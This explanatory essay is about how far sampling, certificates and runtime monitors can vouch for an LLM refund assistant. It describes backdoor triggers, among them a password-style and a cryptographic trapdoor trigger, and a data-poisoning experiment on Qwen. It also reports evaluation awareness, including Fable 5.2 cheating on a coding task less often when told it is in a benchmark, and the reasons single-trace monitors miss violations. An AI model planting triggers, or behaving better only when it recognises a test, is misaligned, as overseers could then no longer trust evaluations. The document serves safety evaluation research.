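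A system can cover additions if it deletes random words instead of hiding them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a certificate of this kind based on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adjustable. But longer additions are still hard to cover. If someone adds r words and the system deletes each word with probability β, all the added words disappear with probability β^r, which again has to be above one half for a majority vote to be safe.

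To cover the addition of a seven-word sentence such as "I am writing this from the train", the system would have to delete more than 90% of the text. To cover an added document of 300 words, it would have to delete about 99.8%, and at that rate most copies of a 50-word ticket would be empty. The shop could apply the deletions only to retrieved documents, but then the assistant would rarely read any of them.

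Replacing a single word can change a fact that matters, as when "I have lost the receipt" becomes "I have found the receipt." A certified radius of one word on such a ticket proves that the system's decision doesn't depend on whether the customer has her receipt. Chen and colleagues also conclude that distance in tokens doesn't match difference in meaning, and they suggest that future methods use a measure that does.

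Some researchers have tried to define the set of contexts by meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which score whether a response is safe. One language model paraphrases each response, another discards paraphrases that change the meaning, and a perfectly robust guard model gives all the remaining ones the same score. This is closer to what the shop needs, but the set contains only the paraphrases that the first model wrote and the second kept, so equal scores on those don't guarantee the same score on a new paraphrase.

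*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes that leave a prompt's meaning intact. It finds that these changes systematically shift the average outputs of a model's components, and that correcting for the shift increases the share of examples with a certificate. Because the changes are random, the certificates don't cover cases where someone deliberately picks the worst change.

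The shop can cover every context in a set if the set is a short list. The headphones ticket has 201 contexts, one without any irrelevant sentence and one with each of the 200. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,800 runs per context, or about 360,000 in total, are enough to estimate all 201 approval rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

### A limit on each reply, whatever the prompt

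Another approach is to restrict the replies instead of the contexts. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) try to stop a chatbot built for one subject from answering questions about others, even under attack. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model trained only on texts about the permitted subject. The guide calculates, from the reply alone and not the prompt, how probable the reply would be as a text on that subject.

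For a prompt x, the main model writes a reply y of N tokens with probability L(y | x), and the guide gives the same reply probability G(y). The system accepts the reply only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a setting that controls how strict the check is. If the reply fails, the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. On any one attempt, the system can return y only if L(y | x) is within the limit, so the chance of returning y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as large:

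probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every possible prompt. It needs no confidence level, but the system must have access to token probabilities.

Suppose k is 5, the system makes one attempt, and the reply has 20 tokens, so 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰. A guide trained only on refund letters might give each token of a letter about tax fraud an average probability of one in 10,000. G(y) is then 10⁻⁸⁰, and the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁰. If the average for an ordinary refund letter is one in ten per token, G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the bound is about 10¹⁰, which doesn't limit the letter's probability because no probability can exceed 1.

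Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. With stricter bounds, the system gave fewer useful answers. On a medical benchmark, the main model scored 73.4% without the check, 66.7% when every off-topic test reply had to have a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

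Each bound covers one exact text, though, and there are many ways to write about tax fraud. If a forbidden answer has 10¹² possible wordings, each with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues accept that they can't add up the bounds for all forbidden texts, so they report the highest bound in a finite test set.

For the refund assistant, approvals and denials are both on topic. The guide was trained on plenty of each, so VALID lets both through. Emde and colleagues note that a guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They also point out that "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about how often to shower, and a guide that isn't given the question can't distinguish the two cases.

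A better guide wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the assistant answers with a single label, the guide gives "deny" a probability of 0.3, and k is 1. With one attempt, the chance of a denial is at most 0.6 for every request, so a remark about a train could still raise it from 0.1 to 0.6. The shop could make the check strict enough to keep the chance of a denial at 0.1, but the same limit would apply to customers whose headphones arrived 45 days ago. The assistant would give "deny" a high probability for their requests, and the system would reject that answer every time. A limit that ignores the context suits things that should never happen, such as refunds on gift cards, which the shop can also block with an explicit rule on actions.

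## What can sampling not rule out about contexts that were never tested?

Smoothing and VALID cover contexts that nobody has tested, but neither covers ordinary remarks in refund requests. For those remarks, the shop has only its certificate from random draws. That certificate applies to last quarter's tickets, not to the ones the assistant will handle next quarter.

### What carries over to new contexts

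Part of the guarantee survives a change in the mix of requests. Suppose that no context is more than B times as likely in use as in testing, and let f(x) be the probability of a failure in context x. Then

failure rate in use = Σ P_use(x) f(x) ≤ B × Σ P_test(x) f(x) = B × failure rate in testing.

If B is 10, a certified bound of 1% becomes 10% at the same confidence level. If some contexts in use could never have come up in testing, B is unbounded and the inequality gives no guarantee.

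Total variation distance gives a second bound, which still works when new contexts appear, as long as they are rare. If the distributions of contexts in testing and in use differ by τ in this distance, the failure rate can rise by at most τ. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this to bound the error from testing on an approximate copy of the real distribution.

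The table applies both bounds to an assistant with a certified flip rate of at most 1%. It assumes that tickets of each kind stay the same and only their shares change.

| Change after testing | B | τ | Bound from B | Bound from τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost receipts rise from 5% to 10% of tickets | 2 | 0.05 | 2% | 6% |
| 2% of tickets concern a product that wasn't on sale before | Unbounded | 0.02 | None | 3% |
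| Tickets about gifts rise from 0.1% to 50% | 500 | 0.50 | None | 51% |
| The shop edits the system prompt | Unbounded | 1 | None | None |

In the last row, editing one word of the system prompt makes every context new. The edit may change very few decisions, but the old sample can't prove that.

If the shop knows which kinds of ticket will become more common, it can certify each kind separately and reweight the bounds, as described earlier for close calls. It can also look for unfamiliar tickets without running the assistant. If someone reads 300 random tickets from this month and finds no new kinds, the shop can be 95% confident that new kinds make up less than 1% of the month's tickets. But the reader may miss a new kind, because a difference that affects the model can look trivial to a person.

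### Two models that look the same in testing

Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error of any tester who has only samples from the test distribution. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on a set of contexts called the trigger set. A random context falls in the trigger set with probability ε in testing and δ in use. The loss gap L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on trigger contexts and its average loss on all others.

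Suppose one ticket in 1,000 last quarter said the item was a gift, but half of all tickets say so in the week after Christmas. The safe assistant decides every ticket correctly, while the unsafe one gets every gift ticket wrong and all others right. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, then ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. A tester runs one of the assistants on m = 100 random tickets from last quarter and has to estimate its share of wrong decisions in the week after Christmas, which is 0 for the safe assistant and 0.5 for the unsafe one.

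1. The probability that none of the 100 tickets mentions a gift is (1 − ε)^m = 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.
2. In that case, both assistants produce the same distribution of outputs, so the tester's estimate can't depend on which assistant it is.
3. The two correct answers are δL = 0.5 apart. An estimate below the midpoint of 0.25 is wrong by more than 0.25 if the assistant is unsafe, and any other estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 if the assistant is safe.
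4. If both assistants are equally likely, the estimate lands on the wrong side of the midpoint with a probability of at least ½ × 0.90. Multiplying this by the error of δL/2 gives

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m ≈ 0.11.

So whatever formula the tester uses, the estimate is off by an average of 11 percentage points or more for at least one of the two assistants. The true minimum is about twice that, because the proof leaves out errors made when the estimate falls on the correct side of the midpoint. A tester who answers 25% is off by 25 points for both assistants.

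More samples help only if they include a gift ticket. Finding the first one takes 1,000 tickets on average, and Srivastava's formula, ln(1/0.05)/ε, gives 2,996 tickets for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, one gift ticket is enough to tell the two models apart only because Srivastava assumes that their outputs on trigger contexts never overlap. If the unsafe assistant denied gift refunds only slightly too often, a single denial would be weak evidence that it was unsafe.

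Certifying the assistant for use after Christmas takes many more tickets. Since B is about 500, the shop would need to bound the failure rate at 0.01% in testing to bound it at 5% in use, which takes about 30,000 tickets without a failure. If someone at the shop thinks to test gift tickets in advance, 60 of them without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate on such tickets at 4.9%. So the lower bound matters most for triggers that nobody has thought of.

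### Testers who choose their questions

A tester can choose each ticket based on earlier answers instead of drawing tickets at random. After one odd denial, they could try similar tickets and find the pattern quickly. Srivastava's second theorem covers these adaptive testers.

The proof gives every possible context a random number between 0 and 1 and puts those with numbers below ε in the trigger set. The numbers for any m contexts are independent, so earlier answers reveal nothing about where the next trigger is. Each new query has a probability ε of finding one, and m queries together have a probability of at most mε. The expected error is at least

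(εL/4)(1 − mε),

which is about 0.0002 for the same ε, m and L.

That is 500 times smaller than the bound for random sampling. A randomly scattered trigger set is also expected to contain only a share ε of the contexts in use, so the unsafe assistant would make about one wrong decision in 1,000. The theorem shows that some rare triggers are impossible to search for efficiently, but not that an adaptive tester would miss a common failure. Triggers in real models may also follow a theme, such as gifts, which makes them easier to find. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testing helps to find them.

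Srivastava uses cryptography to make the failure common in use but still hidden from an adaptive tester. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each context contains two strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x. Random strings almost never satisfy this condition, but someone with the key can compute a π that does for any x, and so can put a trigger in every context in use. In that case δ = 1, and no tester with realistic computing power can tell the unsafe model from the safe one.

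This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, although much of modern cryptography depends on it. It also assumes that the tester has no way to compute f, since otherwise they could pick any π, calculate x = f(π) and submit the pair. If f has to stay secret, a simpler construction works without cryptography. The model could misbehave whenever the context contains a long secret password, which a tester would have practically no chance of guessing.

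Someone has to build the trigger into the model and then include it in an input when the model is in use. A dishonest supplier could do this, and so could an attacker who tampers with the training data and later writes the password in a refund request.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, ran a small attack of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which posts from Telegram war-news channels would get the most forwards. They planted a rare phrase in some training examples of one class. They then certified the model on clean data using conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The method uses past examples to set how large the sets must be to contain the correct label in about 90% of new cases. Coverage is the actual share of sets that contain the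 correct label.

Coverage on clean data stayed at 88–90% however many training examples contained the phrase. But when the phrase was in 20% of one class's examples, adding it to a post from the other class produced the attacker's preferred answer 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without it. That is a lot of training data for an attacker to control, but the experiment shows that a certificate can look the same whether or not someone has tampered with the model.

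### What internal probes add

Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that two models can have identical inputs, outputs and labels in testing yet behave differently in use. They conclude that detecting the difference beforehand requires looking inside the model. But their audit of which words influenced Qwen's decisions missed the planted phrase too, because it used only clean texts. In a simpler model, a similar measure rose as the attack grew stronger, but it reached only 0.18, below the limit of 0.20 used elsewhere in the paper.

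Srivastava presents a more optimistic theorem about probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states. Here the probe indicates whether a trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other contexts it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with a failure probability of η, the theorem calls for

18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

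contexts from use, and as many again from testing. For γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each.

Srivastava's claim that probing bypasses the barrier to output-only testing rests on an unfair comparison, because the theorem gives the tester samples from deployment, which testers in the lower bounds don't have. If the tester can also see the losses on those samples, it doesn't need a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging the losses over about 740 contexts gives the same accuracy and confidence as the theorem.

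The theorem's correction for probe errors is also wrong in general. Suppose a trigger is active in 10% of tickets, always causes a wrong decision, and is the only cause of wrong decisions. A probe that is right 90% of the time, both on tickets with the trigger and on tickets without it, has a quality of 0.8. Half of the tickets it flags are false alarms, so the average loss among flagged tickets is 0.5. The correction should raise this to 1, but Srivastava's formula gives 0.56. With a similar error for the other tickets, the estimated share of wrong decisions is about 1% instead of 10%, and more samples don't correct this.

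A probe could still be useful when nobody observes the losses. A shop often can't tell which refund decisions were wrong, and it can't tell from a single reply whether a remark about a train changed the decision. With a probe of quality 0.8, about 1,150 tickets from use are enough to estimate how often the trigger is active to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the estimate is about half of all tickets, compared with one in 1,000 during testing, the shop knows it has to test the tickets with an active trigger separately.

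But training the probe requires examples of active triggers, which a tester who has never seen a trigger doesn't have. Probes are more practical for conditions that people can name in advance, such as whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. The best probe in each model had an area under the curve above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.7 corresponds to a quality of about 0.3, and estimating how often the condition holds would take about 8,000 tickets instead of 1,150.

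### Failures on new tasks and in later months

These lower bounds describe the worst possible models. Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and a shop can't use them to estimate how likely its own assistant is to have one. But ordinary models do fail in less extreme ways outside the tested distribution.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studied a system that decides whether a model should answer a question or pass it to a person. The model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the system accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold. The procedure uses 200 questions to find a threshold that keeps errors among accepted answers below a limit. A Clopper–Pearson bound, the same kind the shop uses for flips, can then certify the threshold for questions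 from the same source.

Shen took thresholds chosen to keep errors at or below 20% on school science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. All five models in this test exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B got about 12% of the science questions wrong. On TruthfulQA, the system accepted 99.8% of its answers, and 30.8% of those were wrong.

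The thresholds failed partly because the models tended to state high confidence whatever the task. The median was between 80 and 100 for every model and task in the wider study, so a threshold couldn't reliably detect that the questions had become harder. Some of the excess may also have existed before the shift, since only two of these five models had qualified for a certificate on the science questions. The shift is also extreme, because a sample of science questions would never contain a TruthfulQA question. Shen states that the certificate is void under distribution shift.

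Smaller changes over time can also weaken a certificate. Shakhovska and colleagues followed an untampered version of their Qwen model for five months without recalibrating it. The task stayed the same, but the war news changed. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the correct label, fell from 88.6% to 81.1%, and the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 59%.

A similar decline appeared in five simpler types of model on the same data. It also appeared on Reddit posts about the climate, where coverage fell from 94% in 2019 to 85% in 2023. These declines are in correctness, and flip rates may change faster or more slowly. Still, the declines suggest the shop should give its certificate an expiry date even if nobody changes the assistant.

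### When the model changes

The bounds for new contexts assume that the model stays the same. If the provider replaces it, the bounds based on B and τ no longer apply, even if the tickets are identical. The shop could try to extend the certificate to the new model by comparing it with the old one. If their decision probabilities differ by a total variation distance of at most τ on average over the tested contexts, the flip rate can rise by at most 2τ, because each pair contains two runs. But showing that τ is small takes about as much testing as a new certificate.

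The provider may not announce the change, so the shop also needs a way to notice it. A short list of fixed questions may not be enough. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 questions in a test of how AI agents should handle their authority. The test therefore couldn't detect one model replacing the other.

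Even if the 24 questions had been drawn at random, identical answers would show only that the models disagree on less than about 12% of such questions. Qin and colleagues accept that a richer test might distinguish these two models, but a fixed set of questions still certifies only the behaviour it covers. They use this result to argue for their own system of external controls, so they have an interest in showing that behavioural tests fail.

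Repeated sampling can detect much smaller differences than collecting one answer per question. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that regularly sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It converts the first token of each reply into a list of numbers and compares the results with an earlier batch, using a shuffling test similar to that of Rauba and colleagues. The monitor adds up the evidence over successive checks and reports a change when the total is large enough.

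In trials with hourly checks, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the software that runs the model, or the numerical precision. The monitor detected each of these changes at the next check and raised no false alarms. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In use, the monitor reported a change at almost every check of one company's version of the Kimi-K2 model in November 2025, but none in the version run by the model's developer.

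When the monitor reports a change, the shop knows to retest, but not whether the flip rate went up or down. The monitor can also miss differences in the new model that appear on prompts outside the fixed set or after the first token. If the assistant writes a polite opening before its decision, for example, the first token may be the same for an approval and a denial.

### Models that recognise tests

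The model itself can also cause the gap between testing and use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, its trigger set consists of all contexts that don't look like tests. These contexts are almost absent from testing and very common in use, so ε is close to 0 and δ is close to 1. More samples from the same test wouldn't reveal the difference in behaviour.

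Companies' own reports suggest that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report that accompanies a new model) says that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

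An experiment with Fable 5.2 gives some idea of how large such a change could be. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave it a programming task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

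A tester who used only the version with the added sentence would therefore find Fable 5.2 cheating about a fifth as often as it does without that sentence. The result comes from one task and one sentence, which peralice picked because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be the most telling. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Other models also respond to statements about who is watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which ten models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The models chose the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told they would not be, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

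Detecting a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real sessions.

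The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the text succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real sessions only approximately, but their results suggest that a shop can't treat test scores as an upper limit on how well the assistant will behave in use.

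Experiments that directly change a model's recognition that it is being tested have had mixed results. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in that model, it cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but other evaluations changed little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Recognition that a model never puts into words could still affect its answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

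The refund test uses real tickets, which makes it somewhat harder for the model to recognize as a test. But a random sentence about a train in the middle of a complaint may look artificial, and so may a made-up result from the order database. OpenAI found that a model can recognize even tests built from real conversations when the simulated tool results are inconsistent. The shop should therefore put the sentences where a customer might plausibly write them and copy the order records exactly.

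## What can a runtime monitor tell from a single run?

The shop can also check the assistant's decisions while customers are using it. A runtime monitor is a program or model that reads a deployed system's traces and flags or stops some of its runs. It sees actual customer requests, so it doesn't depend on a tester having sampled the right contexts. But it usually sees each request only once.

### Four kinds of monitor

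The simplest runtime monitor is a pattern rule, a short program that searches text for forbidden words or formats, such as any amount above €200. It's fast and always gives the same result for the same text. But it would also flag a letter explaining that the shop can't refund €250.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes such classifiers as fast and cheap but tied to their training data, so a new policy requires new labels and more training. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads a trace and a written policy, then gives a verdict. The shop can change the policy by editing the text, but small edits can also change verdicts that should stay the same.

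The fourth kind comes from runtime verification, which *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) defines as observing a system's executions to determine whether they satisfy a specification. An engineer writes a precise rule about events, such as "The assistant must not send an approval until the order database has confirmed the purchase." Software turns the rule into a state machine that starts in "not confirmed", moves to "confirmed" when the database confirms the purchase, and raises an alarm if an approval comes first.

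| Monitor | What it reads | When it can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | The characters of a request or reply | As soon as the pattern appears, even in the middle of a reply |
| Trained classifier | Usually a whole request or reply | Before the assistant reads the request, or before the customer gets the reply |
| Language-model judge | A reply or a whole trace, plus a written policy | At the same points, after the delay of another model call, or in a later review |
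| Formal monitor | A list of events | Before the event that would break the rule |

A monitor that finds a violation can block the reply or pass the case to a human. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) also describes a system that makes the model try again or decline to answer. Ferrando distinguishes these checks from predictive monitoring, which estimates whether a violation is likely to follow.

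Formal monitors offer the strongest guarantees, but their scope is limited. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor for systems in which several language models work at the same time, with a machine-checked proof that the monitor matches its specification. The proof covers the monitor's conclusions about an observed run, not the system that produced the run. Someone must also convert the text into events before a monitor can check it. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors conversations for sequences such as a harmful request followed by detailed instructions and no refusal, but its formal guarantees apply only after this conversion, so they don't cover errors such as labeling an approval as a question.

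### A denial that looks reasonable

Suppose the customer on the train receives a letter saying the shop can't refund her headphones because she has no receipt. Any of the four monitors would probably let the letter through, because the reason is acceptable under the vague policy and one trace can't show whether the train affected the decision.

The assistant's explanation doesn't settle the question either. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. It didn't give religion as a reason in either case.

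One such pair could be due to chance, because the model answered each version only once. The researchers therefore compared 2,500 pairs. Chance should flip decisions equally often in both directions, but the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (p < 0.000001). Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped pairs, so a judge that looked for religion among the stated reasons would have missed most of them.

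*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It considers the rule that two runs must produce the same result if they differ only in details the system shouldn't use. A single run can't break this rule, because a violation requires two runs with different results. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone, so a monitor that reads one run at a time and never flags a compliant run can't flag anything, however capable it is.

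The main example is an assistant that schedules meetings. It is allowed to reveal which times are free but not why the others are busy. When a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. When the same slot holds a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are both free, so either offer is fine on its own, but together they show that the hidden reason affected the offer.

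Pandey and colleagues gave ten versions of this example to nine language-model judges, three times each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 on a harmless version. When the judges saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The judges included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and all nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so weak models don't explain the low blocking rates. These counts don't measure how often the judges would flag a harmless difference between two runs.

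### How accurate a monitor can be with one trace

If a monitor's users accept some false alarms, a single trace can give them some information. Xu derives a limit on how well any monitor can use that information.

Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from a compliant system and P₁ the distribution from a violating one. The monitor approves or blocks each trace. Its balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the violating traces that it blocks and the compliant traces that it approves. If A is the set of traces it approves, then

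balanced accuracy = ½ [1 − P₁(A)] + ½ P₀(A) = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The last bracket can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, so

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

The best monitor reaches this limit by approving the traces that are more probable under the compliant system. Random choices can't improve on it, because a random monitor's accuracy is the average accuracy of the fixed monitors it mixes.

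Suppose a stable assistant denies 20% of vague refund requests whether or not they mention a train. The monitor receives only requests that mention a train, and has to distinguish this assistant from an unstable one. The table shows three unstable assistants, the first two of which write the same kinds of letter as the stable assistant.

| Denials with the train | Denials without it | TV | Highest balanced accuracy |
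|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 100%, always giving the train as the reason | 20% | 1 | 100% |

In the first row, one customer in five loses her refund because of the train, but the traces look identical to the stable assistant's, so no monitor can do better than chance. In the second row, the best monitor flags every denial. It catches 70% of the unstable assistant's traces and clears 80% of the stable one's, for an average accuracy of 75%. In the third row, a pattern rule that looks for the stated reason is enough to tell the two assistants apart.

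The middle row is consistent with Pandey and colleagues' proof, because the monitor gets above 50% only by flagging a fifth of the stable assistant's traces. The monitor also has little practical value, because if only 1% of all traces came from the unstable assistant, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Someone would also need to know the normal denial rate for such requests to recognize that denials are suspicious.

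### Nine models against a simple check

Xu also measured how close language-model judges come to the limit. The violation was the assistant telling one customer of a service a piece of another's personal data. There were 40 kinds of data, such as delivery addresses, each with four interchangeable values. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong one of four equally plausible addresses, the trace contains no sign of the leak, so the total variation distance is 0.

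To raise the distance, Xu took some of the leaked values from a different kind of data. For example, the assistant might give a customer's delivery address as "O+", a blood type. The distance equals the share of leaks with such a mismatch.

At a distance of 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible result. At a distance of 1, where every leak was a mismatch, they averaged 60.9%, and the best model reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the stated value was on the list for the requested field scored 100%.

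Most of this gap closed when Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested field. The average for the seven models that received it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a distance of 0, the instruction made no real difference (50.3% without it and 49.2% with it), as the bound requires. Anyone who uses a judge should therefore tell it exactly what to check, and use a program for any check that a program can do.

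The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are several generations old. They had only 40 tokens for the verdict, too few to reason in writing first. A newer model with enough tokens to reason might notice a blood type in an address field without being told. But even a better model could not raise the 50% at a distance of 0.

Xu also let the models answer "cannot verify", but on average they did so in only 12.6% of the cases where a single trace was not enough to decide. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless replies.

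Xu made a related mistake with an earlier version of the test. Checks with two leading language models had found all 40 kinds of data undecidable from one trace, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this bias overturned three of Xu's findings. The current version draws the values at random, so the distance of 0 follows from the design and doesn't depend on checks by a language model.

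### An imagined second run and a real one

A monitor could try to predict the output of the missing run. Xu asked the judges to predict what the assistant would have said if another customer's data had been different, and to block the reply if the prediction differed from the real reply. The table gives the judges' average balanced accuracy with and without an explicit rule for the comparison. The first row with a rule gives the results for this prediction method.

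| What the judge has | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The trace and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The trace and the customer's true data (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined run didn't help because the judges usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their predictions matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four values. A real second run helped, but the judges used it well only when they also had the rule.

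Xu didn't test irrelevant remarks in refund requests. Applying the result to them is an inference, based on the fact that both problems depend on how the output would change if one part of the context changed. The bound carries over because it is a theorem about any two distributions of traces, but the measured percentages may not.

A second experiment by Xu is closer to the refund case. It concerned sycophancy, where a model's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. Judges scored 49.6% with one trace and 50.2% with an imagined second run. They averaged 83.9% when they had a real second run, in which the user expressed the opposite opinion, and a rule for comparing the two. But individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored 50%, though it had scored in the high nineties on leaks, and GPT-4o did better without the rule (99%) than with it (89%). A shop therefore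 has to test a judge on the comparison the judge will make. If the assistant's decisions have fixed labels, a program can compare them without error.

### What replay costs

A monitor can get the second run it needs by replaying the first. The shop should do this on a copy of the order system, since a replay on the real one might pay a refund twice.

Random decisions make the result hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant approves the headphones request 90% of the time with or without the train, but this customer happens to get a denial. A replay without the train will then produce an approval 90% of the time, so the monitor will usually raise a false alarm. The rate is this high because the monitor replays only the tickets where the unlikely decision came up. To avoid this, it has to discard the original decision and run both contexts again.

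As calculated earlier, about ten runs per context can reveal a fall from 90% to 40%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200. Replay can therefore catch large effects on single tickets with a small number of runs. To detect small effects, the shop has to combine many tickets, which gives it an average effect but doesn't show whether this customer's denial was affected.

Xu needed far fewer replays because the correct value stayed the same in every run and only the wording around it changed. A leaked value came from a randomly chosen customer each time, so the monitor missed a leak only if every run showed the same value. Judges that compared only the stated value reached 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

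### Choosing what to compare

The monitor also has to compare the right parts of the two replies. Xu tested this with replies that contained the requested value and mentioned another detail in passing, either of which could leak. Comparing only the requested value caught 99.7% of the leaks in that value but just 1.4% of the leaks in the other detail, and flagged 0.9% of harmless traffic. Treating any difference between the replies as a leak caught 90.4% of the leaks in the other detail but flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic.

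A simple model explains this trade-off. Each part of a reply has some chance q of changing harmlessly between two runs. If these changes are independent, the monitor raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…,

with one factor for each part it compares. Adding a part helps when the extra violations it reveals outweigh the extra false alarms.

Suppose the train affects exactly one part of the letter on a clear-cut ticket. It changes the decision in 80% of these cases, the amount in 15% and the rest of the wording in 5%. Between runs with the same context, the decision changes 2% of the time, the amount 5% and the wording 50%.

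| Parts compared | Effects of the train caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 80% | 2% | 89% |
| Decision and amount | 95% | 7% | 94% |
| Everything | 100% | 53% | 73% |

The shop should compare the amount as well as the decision, but not the wording. It can't learn which parts to compare by replaying more often. If the train affects only the headphones' return deadline, and nobody thought to compare deadlines, the monitor will miss the effect however many runs it makes.

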